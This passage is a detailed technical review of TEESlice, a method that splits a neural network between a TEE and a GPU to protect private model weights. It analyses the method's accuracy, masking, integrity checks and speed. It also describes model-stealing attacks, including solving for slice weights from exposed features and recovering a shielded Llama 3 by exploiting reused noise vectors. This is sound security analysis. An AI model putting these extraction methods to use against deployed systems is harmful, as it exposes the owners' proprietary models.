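The pruning rule lets a hybrid model lose at most 1% of the original model's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a hybrid for each of the 20 fine-tuned models from their attack tests. They report an average loss of 0.34% and conclude that TEESlice does not undermine accuracy. The table gives the test accuracies in percent, published in 2023 and 2024, with the original model first, the hybrid second and the change in percentage points in brackets. The last column averages the four changes, each relative to the original model's accuracy.

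| Original model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.71 → 86.37 (+2.66) | 56.46 → 61.96 (+5.50) | 76.54 → 80.17 (+3.63) | 89.42 → 88.92 (−0.50) | +4.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.47 → 93.65 (−1.82) | 79.94 → 76.79 (−3.15) | 87.51 → 86.22 (−1.29) | 86.97 → 88.24 (+1.27) | −1.5% |
| ResNet34 | 91.11 → 91.75 (+0.64) | 81.00 → 76.53 (−4.47) | 88.22 → 86.15 (−2.07) | 87.69 → 89.55 (+1.86) | −1.3% |
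| VGG16 | 91.62 → 93.06 (+1.44) | 73.03 → 73.11 (+0.08) | 89.67 → 89.42 (−0.25) | 89.19 → 89.46 (+0.27) | +0.4% |
| VGG19 | 92.48 → 92.70 (+0.22) | 71.38 → 73.15 (+1.77) | 89.62 → 90.70 (+1.08) | 89.96 → 89.46 (−0.50) | +0.8% |

The 0.34% excludes AlexNet, whose hybrids improved so much that including them would turn the average loss into a gain of about 0.6%. Leaving them out was the stricter choice. The other 16 pairs in the table give a mean relative loss of 0.36%, or 0.31 percentage points, so the published average is about right. (The conference paper by Zhang and colleagues prints only eight of these pairs, with a mean loss of 0.52%, but gives the same 0.34%. They probably calculated it from the larger set.)

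This small average combines nine gains with seven losses, and the three largest changes are all losses. On CIFAR-100, the hybrid that replaced ResNet34 lost 4.47 points, and the one that replaced ResNet18 lost 3.15. Five of the 16 hybrids fall outside the 1% tolerance, and all five replaced a ResNet. Most of the VGG hybrids gained accuracy, which offsets much of the loss in the average.

A loss expressed as a share of accuracy also looks small when the original model is very accurate. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the drop from 95.47% to 93.65% raises the number of mistakes per 10,000 images from 453 to 635, an increase of 40%. A hybrid that just met the 1% rule would still make about 21% more mistakes than the original. The firm with the skin-cancer app would need a separate limit on missed melanomas, because a missed cancer and a false alarm lower overall accuracy by the same amount.

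### What the significance test can show

Li and colleagues also compared the originals and hybrids, again without AlexNet, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the changes by size, ignoring direction, then compares the sum of the ranks for gains with the sum for losses. For the 16 pairs in the table, the ranks add up to 62 for gains and 74 for losses, and a perfect balance would be 68 each. The published p-value is 0.75, and recalculating it from the table gives about 0.76. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, an imbalance at least this large would occur about three times in four.

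The result gives no reason to think that hybrids are worse on average across this mix of networks and datasets. Li and colleagues go further and infer that pruning has little effect on accuracy, but a test on a few very mixed results can easily miss a real loss. A 95% confidence interval for the mean relative change, calculated from the same 16 pairs, runs from a loss of about 1.5% to a gain of about 0.8%. The data are therefore compatible with no average loss or with one larger than the pruning rule allows.

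Showing that two sets of models are equally accurate requires an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. If the limit is 1%, these 16 pairs do not rule out a loss above it. The true uncertainty is probably larger than calculated, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent although they share four datasets and one backbone.

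The Wilcoxon test is even less useful for a single network. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, so the accuracy loss for ResNet18 could not have been significant even if the hybrid had been less accurate on every dataset.

CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, and choosing a different set of that size would typically shift the accuracy difference between two such models by about 0.6 points. The drop of 3.15 points is more than five times that, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. The table gives only one accuracy per model, though, so it does not show how much the results would vary if Li and colleagues repeated the training.

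### One backbone for every hybrid

All the hybrids use a ResNet18 backbone, whichever network they replace. In the AlexNet row, the firm would be replacing an old network with a more capable one as well as adding private slices. Li and colleagues attribute the AlexNet gains to the backbone's larger capacity.

The same problem affects the VGG rows. On CIFAR-100, a conventionally fine-tuned VGG16 scored 73.03% and a fine-tuned ResNet18 scored 79.94%. A firm that replaced its VGG16 with the hybrid, which scored 73.11%, would lose no accuracy but would be 6.83 points below a fine-tuned ResNet18. For ResNet34, the mismatch makes the hybrid look worse. The original ResNet34 beat the original ResNet18 by 1.06 points on CIFAR-100, so about that much of the hybrid's 4.47-point loss may come from using a smaller network.

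Only the ResNet18 row compares a network with a divided version of itself. The hybrid lost accuracy on three datasets and gained on UTKFace, for an average loss of 1.25 points, or about 1.5% in relative terms. That is roughly four times the published average. This estimate rests on only four pairs, but it is the most direct measure of how much accuracy a convolutional network loses from the separation.

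For any one dataset, the five hybrids combine the same public network with the same kind of slice, yet on CIFAR-100 their accuracies range from 61.96% to 76.79%. This is probably because TEESlice ties both the accuracy target for pruning and the training time to the original model. The hybrid replacing AlexNet needed only about 55.9% accuracy to pass. A firm that starts with a weak model could therefore ship a hybrid far less accurate than its backbone allows. It could avoid this by basing the target on a copy of the backbone network that has been fine-tuned well in the conventional way.

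Some of the original models look weak. On CIFAR-10, the original ResNet34 scored 4.36 points below the shallower ResNet18, which is unusual within the same family and suggests poor training. The ResNet34 hybrid scored 0.64 points above its own original but 3.72 points below the original ResNet18.

Other papers report different baseline accuracies for an unprotected ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), a draft paper on disguising weights, reports 80.00%, Mao and colleagues report 74.68%, and Sun and colleagues report 60.72%. The TEESlice hybrid, at 76.79%, would look like a 16-point improvement over the last of these.

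### An earlier design with only the last layers private

*eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) fixed the partition before training, as TEESlice later did. It kept the early layers of a public network unchanged, trained only the last layers on private data and ran those layers inside an SGX enclave. This design relied on a common finding that early layers tend to remain general feature extractors during fine-tuning, while the final layers change the most. In its VGG16 model, about 14 million public weights stayed outside the enclave and about 5 million private ones went inside.

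The accuracy loss was measured by training each network twice on the same private data, once with all its weights trainable and once with the public layers frozen. This isolates the effect of freezing better than most of the comparisons in the TEESlice table do, because both runs use the same network.

| Public training data | Private task | All weights trained | Last layers trained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
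| ImageNet photographs | 67 kinds of indoor scene | 59.7% | 57.1% | 2.6 points |
| Photographs of places | 67 kinds of indoor scene | 62.9% | 60.1% | 2.8 points |
| Book reviews | Star ratings of CD reviews | 48.5% | 47.0% | 1.5 points |

These are relative losses of about 3% to 4.5%. The text result is very imprecise because the test set had only 200 reviews, so a 1.5-point difference is three reviews. The scene results are based on 1,340 images, so 2.6 points is about 35 images.

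Zhang and colleagues measured a much larger accuracy drop, averaging 34%, when they tested eNNclave on their own networks and datasets, and they left it out of their security comparison for that reason. But they made only the last layer private, whereas Schlögl and Böhme had made the last five layers private for images and the last six for text. A single final layer can only compute weighted sums of the features it receives, while several layers with non-linear steps between them can first combine those features into new ones. It is also unclear whether Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer after putting a public backbone in front of it. Without retraining, the layer would receive features it had not been trained on.

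The 34% may even be a misprint. Both versions of the TEESlice paper describe it as about ten times TEESlice's own loss, but that loss is 0.34%, so 34% is 100 times as large. A drop of 3.4% would fit the description and agree with Schlögl and Böhme's results. But 34% could also be correct, because a private last layer can do very badly. In Morgado and Vasconcelos's NetTailor experiments, training only a new classifier gave an average accuracy about a quarter lower than training small layers at many depths. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

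Placing slices at many depths helps because a network discards information from layer to layer. A backbone trained on everyday photographs learns to discard many small differences in colour, because lighting can change an object's colour without changing what the object is. In a picture of a mole, a slight change of shade might matter a great deal. If the backbone has removed that difference before the final layers, private training there cannot recover it. An early slice receives features that still contain the difference, and it can strengthen the difference or carry it around the block that would have removed it. The slice's output then passes through the remaining frozen blocks, so a small early correction can change the features computed in much of the backbone.

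Placing slices at many depths complicates the system because data must move repeatedly between the TEE and the GPU. The eNNclave design passes data into the enclave only once, near the end of the network, and all later computation stays inside.

### What should make the cost larger or smaller

The distance between the public and private data should matter, and the NetTailor experiments suggest how. With a frozen ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, adding small layers at many depths beat training only a new final classifier by 9.8 points on flowers, 12.5 on birds, 17.4 on paintings, 29.6 on sketches and 37.8 on cars. Paintings and sketches look least like ImageNet photographs, and the backbone's features suited them poorly. Yet the largest gap was on cars, which are ordinary photographs. A private task can therefore be far from the public data, even when the images look similar, because it depends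 on details the backbone wasn't trained to distinguish.

These gaps show how much a backbone needs adapting, but not how much accuracy is still missing afterwards. NetTailor came within about half a point of full fine-tuning on house numbers, flowers and common objects. Accuracy barely dropped on house numbers even though they look nothing like most of ImageNet, probably because digits are easy to recognise and there were plenty of examples. A task far from ImageNet with subtle classes and few labels would be a harder test, and classifying clinical photographs could easily be such a task.

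Pretraining on a public dataset closer to the private task does not necessarily reduce the accuracy lost to separation. When Schlögl and Böhme replaced the ImageNet network with one trained on photographs of places, accuracy on indoor scenes rose by 3.0 points with frozen layers and by 3.2 points with full training, so the gap between the two hardly changed. By the same reasoning, a public network trained on skin images might make the firm's hybrid more accurate without bringing it any closer to the accuracy of a fine-tuned model.

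The backbone's capacity is easier to change. On common objects from the Pascal VOC collection, NetTailor adapted a ResNet50 to 83.2% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for a ResNet18, even after removing enough blocks to leave the two networks nearly the same size. A larger backbone could help TEESlice recover accuracy with fairly low overhead, since the GPU does most of the extra work, though the TEE still has to run the backbone's non-linear layers. Li and colleagues used only ResNet18 in these tests, so they did not measure how much a larger convolutional backbone would help.

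The firm can also keep more slices, but this requires more computation inside the TEE. For the ResNet18 original, the private slices in the final hybrid needed 3.80% of the original's computation on CIFAR-10 and 5.33% on CIFAR-100. The hybrid still lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. NetTailor's near-match with fine-tuning is a hopeful sign, but NetTailor pruned its small layers only lightly, so its results do not show how quickly accuracy falls when TEESlice prunes slices round after round. The TEESlice accuracy table does not show this either, because it gives only the accuracy at the end of each search.

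The datasets in that table are also fairly favorable to the method. ImageNet covers the everyday subjects of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 well, and STL-10's images come from ImageNet. The face photographs in UTKFace differ more from ImageNet, but all five hybrids scored between 88.24% and 89.55% on that four-way task, which leaves little room for differences to appear.

### Has anyone repeated the measurements?

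As of December 2026, there appears to be no clearly independent measurement of TEESlice's accuracy. The nearest is a comparison by Mao and colleagues, who built their own system by modifying the TEESlice code. They list TEESlice results for AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which again show gains for AlexNet and VGG16 and losses for ResNet18.

Mao and colleagues report that ResNet18 loses 1.82 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.15 on CIFAR-100. Both losses match the earlier TEESlice results to the hundredth of a point, although the original CIFAR-100 model was 5.26 points less accurate in Mao and colleagues' table. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce both losses exactly. Mao and colleagues may have applied the published losses to their own baseline, so their table adds little evidence about the size of the loss.

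Sun and colleagues tested seven alternatives to their own method in 2025, but not TEESlice. Zheng and colleagues rate eNNclave's accuracy as "Medium" in a comparison table but did not measure it, and they did not test TEESlice. No published test seems to cover a private slice on medical images or another specialised domain of similar difficulty.

Newer rivals to TEESlice disguise a finished model's weights but are meant to compute the same function as the original, so they need not lose any accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that their disguised models gave the same top answer as the originals in every test. Compared with such systems, even the 1.25 points that TEESlice loses in the ResNet18 row are a disadvantage, which it has to make up for in security or speed.

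## How do the slice and the backbone compute together without revealing the data between them?

The TEE and the GPU exchange features many times during each prediction. If the TEE sent these features unprotected, the phone's owner could work out the slices' weights without looking inside the TEE.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a private layer whose inputs and outputs are visible. Suppose a tiny slice computes *y* = *a*·*x*₁ + *b*·*x*₂, where *a* and *b* are secret weights. An observer sees that the inputs (1, 2) give 8 and the inputs (3, 1) give 9. The observer can then solve *a* + 2*b* = 8 and 3*a* + *b* = 9 to get *a* = 2 and *b* = 3.

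A real slice has more weights, but it also gives the attacker more equations. With 64 input channels, each output channel depends on 64 weights and a constant, and the slice uses the same 65 numbers at every position of the grid. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid early in a ResNet18 has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, so a single photograph could be enough to work out those numbers. Non-linear steps between private layers make the equations harder to solve, but Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can still train a substitute on the observed pairs.

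The TEE has to hide the slices' outputs, because they go back into a backbone that runs on the GPU. Hiding the inputs to the first slice would not help, since the attacker chose the photograph and can calculate those inputs with the public backbone.

### Which processor does what

The GPU runs the backbone's linear layers, and the TEE runs everything else. For each backbone convolution, the TEE masks the current features and sends them to the GPU, which applies the convolution and returns the result. The TEE then removes the mask, applies ReLU, adds the output of any slice that joins at that point, and masks the new features for the next convolution. A standard ResNet18 has 20 convolutions, so data move between the TEE and the GPU often. These transfers took about 36% of the inference time in Zhang and colleagues' prototype.

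The non-linear layers stay in the TEE partly because they take little compute and partly because masking doesn't work on them. For example, ReLU turns −5 into 0. If the TEE masked the −5 by adding 20, the GPU would apply ReLU to 15 and return 15. The TEE would then subtract ReLU(20) = 20 and get −5 instead of 0.

For a linear layer *g*, by contrast, *g*(*h* + *r*) = *g*(*h*) + *g*(*r*). The TEE can add a random *r* to the features *h*, let the GPU do the heavy arithmetic, and subtract *g*(*r*) afterwards. (Attention, the central operation in transformers, resists this treatment because it multiplies secret features by each other.)

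### Masking the features

TEESlice takes its masking method from Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh designed to hide a client's data from a cloud server. Slalom doesn't hide the network's weights from the server, but this isn't a problem for TEESlice because the backbone is public.

The method uses arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Here is a layer with two weights and one output, using *p* = 97:

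1. The TEE rounds the features to 8-bit whole numbers. If each unit stands for 0.025, the features 0.10 and 0.05 become *h* = (4, 2). The weights also have to be whole numbers, here *w* = (3, 5). The correct answer is 3·4 + 5·2 = 22.
2. The TEE adds a random pad, *r* = (90, 50), and sends the GPU the masked features (94, 52).
3. The GPU computes 3·94 + 5·52 = 542 and returns the remainder, 57.
4. The TEE subtracts the pad's image, which is the result of applying the same layer to the pad alone. Here it is 3·90 + 5·50 = 520, with remainder 35. The TEE gets 57 − 35 = 22.

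The pad doesn't depend on the photograph, so the TEE or the firm can calculate the pad's transformed value in advance. During the prediction, the TEE only has to add and subtract.

An attacker who sees the masked value 94 learns nothing about the feature, 4. The feature could have been 4 with a pad of 90, 10 with a pad of 84, or 96 with a pad of 95, since 96 and 95 add up to 191, which leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 97. Every possible feature matches exactly one pad, and all the pads are equally likely. Taking the remainder is essential because, with ordinary addition and pads from 0 to 96, a masked value of 0 could only come from a feature of 0.

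Zhang and colleagues describe the masked data as provably secure against any cryptanalysis. This is strictly true only if the pads are truly random and the TEE never reuses them. Slalom generates its pads from a short secret seed with AES, a standard cipher, so its secrecy also depends on the assumption, very safe in practice, that nobody can predict the cipher's output.

### How large the prime has to be

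Both versions of the TEESlice paper say that the TEE recovers the right answer as long as *p* is greater than 2⁸, or 256. That is enough to represent an 8-bit input, but a layer's output can be much larger than its inputs.

Repeating the example with *p* = 17 shows the problem. Both features are still below *p*. The pad becomes (5, 16) and the masked features become (9, 1). The GPU computes 3·9 + 5·1 = 32 and returns the remainder, 15. The pad's image is 95, with remainder 10, so the TEE gets 15 − 10 = 5 instead of 22. The method recovers only the true answer's remainder after division by 17, so the TEE can't distinguish 22 from 5 or 39, which also leave remainder 5.

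The published derivation takes remainders of the inputs but not of the outputs. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the mask then fails to cancel whenever a feature plus its pad reaches *p*. With *p* = 97 and the pad (95, 50), the masked features are (2, 52). Without remainders on the outputs, the TEE would compute 266 − 535 = −269. Taking the remainder recovers the correct result, 22, only because it is less than 97.

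So *p* has to exceed the whole range of possible outputs, including negative ones, which the method stores as remainders near the top of the range from 0 to *p* − 1. A ResNet18 convolution with 64 input channels adds up 9 × 64 = 576 products. If features run from 0 to 255 and weights from −127 to 127, the sum could reach about 18.7 million in either direction, so *p* would have to exceed 37 million to be safe in every case. A *p* of 257, the smallest prime that meets the published condition, would garble most results.

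Real sums are usually far from these extremes because positive and negative products cancel. Tramèr and Boneh require *p* to be larger than every value in the computation. They chose 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213, after finding that the values in their networks stayed below 2²⁴. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number up to that size exactly. But multiplying masked features by weights produces larger numbers, so Slalom's GPU has to use slower 64-bit arithmetic. The rounding also lowered a ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet slightly, from 76.9% to 76.4%.

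The TEESlice prototype reuses code from Slalom, so it may well use a large enough prime, and the mistake may be only in the written condition. A firm building its own version would need to measure the range on the finished hybrid model, because the private slices change the features that enter later backbone layers. A prime that suits the public network might therefore be too small for the hybrid, which would make some predictions wrong without any warning, though it would not expose any weights.

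### Checking the GPU's answers

The mask hides the features but doesn't stop an attacker from changing them. If the GPU returns 58 instead of 57 in the example, the TEE removes the mask and gets 23 instead of 22. The attacker has raised the hidden answer by 1 without knowing what it was, and can watch whether the final label changes. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker could repeat such small changes and gradually infer what the TEE is protecting.

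Some earlier systems check for tampering by sending the GPU the same job twice and comparing the answers. Masking helps, because a fresh pad makes the second job look different from the first. But an attacker who added 1 to every answer from a layer would still pass the check, since both answers would be wrong by the same amount.

TEESlice and Slalom use a test that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Write the layer's weights as a matrix *W*, so that the correct output is *y* = *hW*. In advance, the TEE picks a secret random vector *s* with one number for each output and computes *t* = *Ws*. When a result *y* comes back and the TEE has removed the mask, it checks whether

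*y*·*s* = *h*·*t* (mod *p*)

A correct answer always passes because both sides equal *hWs*. For example, if the earlier layer gains a second output with weights (2, 1), the features (4, 2) give *y* = (22, 10). If *s* = (6, 11), then *t* = (40, 41). The left side is 22·6 + 10·11 = 242, and the right side is 4·40 + 2·41 = 242. If the GPU tampers with the answer and returns (23, 10), the left side becomes 248 and the test fails.

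Let *d* be the difference between the false output and the true one. The false output passes only if *d*·*s* = 0 (mod *p*). At least one entry of *d*, say *d*ⱼ, is not zero, so whatever the other entries of *s* are, at most one value of *s*ⱼ makes the sum zero. If the TEE draws each entry of *s* from *N* possible values, a false output passes with a probability of at most 1/*N*.

Slalom draws each vector entry from about a million values and runs the test twice with different vectors, which lowers the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion per layer. For a 50-layer network, Tramèr and Boneh put the chance of accepting any false result at less than 1 in 22 billion.

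This bound depends on keeping *s* secret. An attacker who knew that *s* was (6, 11) could add 11 to the first output and subtract 6 from the second. The false answer (33, 4) would pass, because 33·6 + 4·11 is also 242. The TEE has to hide *t* as well, because *W* is public in TEESlice and *t* = *Ws* would give the attacker equations for *s*. The TEE can safely reuse *s* because the GPU never receives it. Using it for *n* checks multiplies the chance of error by at most *n*.

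The test also takes much less computation than redoing the layer. For a convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 56-by-56 grid, the GPU does about 115.6 million multiplications. One run of the test needs one multiplication for each input and output number, or about 0.4 million.

Slalom tests every linear layer on every run. Zhang and colleagues write that TEESlice can do so "periodically", but they don't give an interval. Periodic testing could weaken the guarantee considerably. If the TEE tested a random 10% of results, an attacker who falsified ten results would escape detection about 35% of the time. A firm that wants Slalom's guarantee has to test every result, and the TEE should refuse further work after a failure so that the attacker can't try again.

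### Supplying enough pads

Each pad is safe to use only once. Suppose the TEE masks the features (4, 2) and later the features (7, 2) with the same pad, (90, 50). The GPU receives (94, 52) and then (0, 52), because 7 + 90 = 97, which is 0 modulo 97. Subtracting the first result from the second modulo 97 gives (3, 0), so the attacker learns that the first feature rose by 3 and the second stayed the same. The attacker can use such differences to form equations for a slice's weights, just as it could with the features themselves.

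The TEE therefore needs new pads for every photograph. The 64-channel convolution above has 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 inputs and the same number of outputs. With Slalom's prime, each number needs 3 bytes, so for one photograph, this layer's pad takes about 0.6 MB and the convolution's output for that pad takes another 0.6 MB. If the TEE regenerates the pad from a seed, as Slalom does, only the output needs to be stored. For all 20 convolutions of a ResNet18, these stored outputs add up to roughly 7.5 MB per photograph.

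Li and colleagues describe two ways to calculate these images. The TEE can do it while the phone is idle, but an image takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself, so the slow processor still does all the work that the GPU was meant to take over, only earlier. Alternatively, the firm can calculate the images on its own servers and send them to the phone, which uses storage and bandwidth. Their survey lists the need to precompute pads as a limitation of Slalom, Magnitude and ShadowNet, and TEESlice has the same limitation.

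In a summary published with the conference paper, its reviewers also worried that heavy long-term use could exhaust the pads and add overhead that the experiments had not measured. They accepted the paper partly because several earlier systems use similar masking and nobody had decisively shown it to be insecure or impractical. Zhang and colleagues replied that the TEE never reuses a mask and doesn't need an endless supply. The firm would install a modest number of pads at setup, and the TEE would request a new batch when fewer than, say, 5% remained.

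This is reasonable for the skin-cancer app. Someone who checks ten moles a month would use about 75 MB of pad images, which the phone could download over Wi-Fi. It works much less well for continuous use, because an app analysing video at 30 frames a second would use more than 220 MB of pads every second, far more than a phone could keep downloading. Even the skin-cancer app could work offline only until its pads ran out.

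The reply also leaves out what happens when the phone restarts. Slalom keeps its pad images in ordinary storage, encrypted and with a code that reveals any alteration. But the phone's owner could save a copy of that storage, use up some pads and then restore the copy. The code wouldn't reveal this because the restored data would be genuine, just out of date, so the TEE might use the same pads again. To prevent this, the TEE needs a record of used pads that survives a restart and that the owner can't restore to an earlier version.

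### What happens when a system economises on noise

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found that getting around the supply problem by reusing a few random vectors defeats the protection. This shortcut stores the vectors with their images and mixes them in new proportions for each mask. Each mask then looks new, and the TEE can get its image with little computation by mixing the stored images in the same proportions.

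The flaw is easiest to see with one stored vector, such as (1, 2). Every mask is then (*a*, 2*a*) for some random *a*, so the GPU receives *h*₁ + *a* and *h*₂ + 2*a*. Subtracting twice the first from the second cancels *a* and leaves *h*₂ − 2*h*₁, an unmasked combination of the features. Storing more vectors hides more combinations, but any fixed set much smaller than the number of features leaves most combinations exposed.

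Saini and colleagues demonstrated the problem in simulations of two kinds of system. One was modelled on TransLinkGuard, which protects a language model by shuffling its weights and keeping the order secret in the TEE. With ten stored vectors, they recovered the order for one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about six minutes. One layer of a 405-billion-parameter model took about 100 minutes. Repeating this for every layer yields the complete model, and their reconstructed Llama 3 scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original.

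Saini and colleagues also attacked the method that SOTER and a system called TSQP use to catch falsified results. These systems hide test inputs with known answers among the real data sent to the GPU, and they build every test input from the same few stored vectors. The researchers could tell the tests from the real data, so an attacker could answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. Freivalds' test also reuses a secret vector, but it doesn't have this weakness because the vector never leaves the TEE.

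The study also lists ShadowNet and SLIP, another scheme for protecting weights, among systems that mask data in the TEE and later remove the mask's effect, but it does not demonstrate an attack on either. Saini and colleagues argue that ShadowNet would need the same shortcut to run large language models at a practical speed.

Storing more vectors only slowed the attack, and mixing a random subset of them each time only increased the number of samples the attacker needed. Pads that are fresh and independent every time prevent the attack because they leave no fixed pattern to remove. TEESlice is safe from this attack if it follows its rule of never reusing a pad. If a firm adopted the shortcut to save space, the attacker could remove the masks, recover the features, and use them to work out the slices.

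Mixing stored vectors is tempting because it is much faster. In tests with Llama 3 on an SGX processor, generating fresh noise and calculating its effect on the spot was 37 to 55 times slower. With a prompt of 128 tokens, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds instead of 3.61. Saini and colleagues did not time Zhang and colleagues' proposal that the firm calculate the effect of fresh noise in advance. That would avoid most of the delay but require a steady supply of new noise data.

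## How much time and memory does the arrangement need?

The slices, the masking and the constant data transfer between processors slow a hybrid model down. Li and colleagues measured the overhead by the arithmetic done inside the TEE, the images processed per second and the secure memory used. Their figures date from 2023 and 2024.

### How much arithmetic stays inside the TEE

The private slices needed an average of 3.44% of the original model's arithmetic across the 20 combinations of network and dataset. The share ranged from 0.27% for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The earlier schemes needed 82% to 97% to stop model stealing.

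Against membership inference alone, three of those schemes needed average shares of 46% to 71%, while shielding deep layers needed 20.97%. Li and colleagues leave out the 20.97% figure when they give the range for other defences as 45.98% to 97.02%, though it is still six times TEESlice's average. In three of the 20 cases, shielding randomly chosen layers stopped membership inference with a smaller share than TEESlice used, but stopping theft in those cases required shielding the whole model.

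The wide range in TEESlice's shares comes mostly from the size of the original models. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, AlexNet does about 0.7 billion multiplications, ResNet18 about 1.8 billion and VGG19 about 19.6 billion. Multiplying each network's total by its published shares gives roughly 50 to 100 million multiplications inside the TEE in all 20 cases. The slices do a similar amount of work whichever network they help replace, because they always attach to a ResNet18.

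### Speed on the test machine

Li and colleagues timed the hybrids and the fully shielded models on the same desktop, which had an Intel Core i7-8700 and a GTX 1080 graphics card. They ran each test ten times with SGX's protections switched on. The table gives speeds in images per second, and the hybrids' ranges cover the four datasets.

| Original model | Whole original in TEE | Hybrid, no GPU | Hybrid with GPU | Unprotected original, no GPU | Unprotected original on GPU |
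|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.56 | 35–58 | 41–86 | 60.97 | 495.27 |
| ResNet18 | 7.67 | 38–49 | 47–65 | 79.54 | 288.56 |
| ResNet34 | 3.74 | 38–49 | 40–61 | 45.52 | 101.51 |
| VGG16 | 1.55 | 35–53 | 42–73 | 11.22 | 103.10 |
| VGG19 | 1.27 | 41–53 | 52–71 | 9.42 | 83.59 |

Every hybrid passed the real-time threshold of 30 images a second, even without the GPU. With the GPU, the ResNet18 hybrids ran 6 to 8.5 times faster than the fully shielded original. They were still 4.4 to 6.2 times slower than the unprotected original on the same GPU, and slower than the unprotected original on the CPU alone.

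The published average speed-up is 23.32 times, but it combines very different comparisons. (One summary line in the paper gives 18.37, which doesn't match the table.) The hybrids' row averages range from 54 to 61 images a second, while the shielded originals range from 1.27 to 7.67. The largest speed-up, 56 times, compares a hybrid built on a ResNet18 with a shielded VGG19, which does about 11 times as much arithmetic as the ResNet18.

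A firm willing to replace its VGG19 with a smaller network could also put a complete ResNet18 inside the TEE, which would be six times faster even without slices. The ResNet18 row separates the benefit of the slices from that of a smaller network, and its average speed-up is about 7.6 times.

With the backbone on the ordinary processor, the hybrids were on average 18.11 times faster than the shielded originals, and moving it to the GPU raised their speed by only about 30%. The unprotected originals, by contrast, ran 2.2 to 9.2 times faster on the GPU than on the processor. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to communication, because data for the GPU have to cross the PCIe bus to a separate card, while data for the processor stay in main memory.

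### Where the time goes

Li and colleagues divide a hybrid's inference time as follows. The last column applies their percentages to the ResNet18 hybrids' average time of about 17 milliseconds per image.

| Work | Share of time | Approximate time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Private slices in the TEE | 40.49% | 7 ms |
| Data transfer between TEE and GPU | 35.61% | 6 ms |
| Backbone's non-linear layers in the TEE | 20.96% | 4 ms |
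| Backbone's convolutions on the GPU | 2.84% | 0.5 ms |

The slices take about as long as expected from their share of the arithmetic. They run in 7 milliseconds, about 5% of the 130 milliseconds that a whole ResNet18 needs inside SGX. This is close to the network's average shielded share of 4.38%. If only the slices took time, the hybrid would run about 20 times faster than the whole network inside SGX. The actual speedup is 7.6 times because transfers and non-linear layers, which the shielded share barely reflects, also take time.

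More pruning could therefore make the model at most 1.7 times faster, even if the firm could remove every slice without losing accuracy. Later work on language models met the same bottleneck. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports excessive delay from communication with the TEE when it holds all the privately trained layers.

The half a millisecond recorded for the backbone looks too short. An unprotected ResNet18 took 3.5 milliseconds on this GPU, and moving the non-linear layers to the TEE is unlikely to explain the difference. Software often hands work to a GPU without waiting for it to finish, so a simple timer can count time spent waiting for the GPU as transfer time. If that happened here, a slower GPU would delay the hybrid more than the breakdown implies.

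The prototype also probably did not use the 64-bit arithmetic that Slalom needs for its large prime. A GTX 1080 does 64-bit arithmetic at one thirty-second of its normal speed. At that rate, a ResNet18's convolutions alone would take about 13 milliseconds, but one of the hybrids finished its entire prediction in under 12. A firm that needed the larger number range on this card could expect lower speeds than the published ones. The breakdown has no separate entry for Freivalds' test either, so it is unclear whether the timings include checking every result from the GPU.

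### Secure memory

The hybrids used 31.92 to 63.79 MB of SGX memory, with an average of 45 MB. The limit on the test machine was about 93 MB. According to Intel, most SGX computers reserve 128 or 256 MB, and programs inside the enclave can use only about 93 to 96 MB of a 128 MB reservation.

This is a large saving for a VGG16, which needs about 550 MB, but a much smaller one for a ResNet18. Mao and colleagues put the weights of an ordinary ResNet18 at 42.73 MB, while its hybrids used 31.92 to 56.92 MB. The complete ResNet18 would also need memory for its features, but it might well fit within 93 MB. The slices' weights are a small part of the hybrids' memory use, since even a slice on 512 channels takes only about 1 MB. Most of the rest is probably features, masks and program code.

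### What the timings leave out

Li and colleagues treat the preparation of pads as offline work and exclude it from all these timings.

That is fair if the firm's servers do the work. If the TEE does it, running the backbone's convolutions on the pads takes close to the 130 milliseconds that a whole ResNet18 needs inside SGX. Adding the 17 milliseconds for the prediction gives about 147 milliseconds per photograph, or 6.8 images a second, compared with 7.67 for the fully shielded ResNet18. Under continuous use, a hybrid that makes its own pads would therefore be no faster than the fully shielded model. It would be faster only when the device had idle time between photographs.

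Pads from the firm's servers also take up memory, about 7.5 MB per photograph. A ResNet18 hybrid using 42 MB would leave room in secure memory for about six photographs' worth of pads. The TEE would have to load and decrypt the rest from ordinary storage as needed.

### Do the figures hold on other hardware?

As of December 2026, Mao and colleagues seem to have published the only timing of TEESlice by an outside group. They compared it with their own system, Amulet, on a laptop with a 10th-generation Intel processor and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super. Amulet ran 8 to 9 times faster than a model kept wholly inside the TEE, and about 2 to 3 times faster than TEESlice. These figures imply that TEESlice was roughly 3 to 4.5 times faster than keeping the whole model in the TEE, well below the 7.6 times that Li and colleagues report for ResNet18. Mao and colleagues had an interest in Amulet looking faster,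 but they ran both systems on the same machine.

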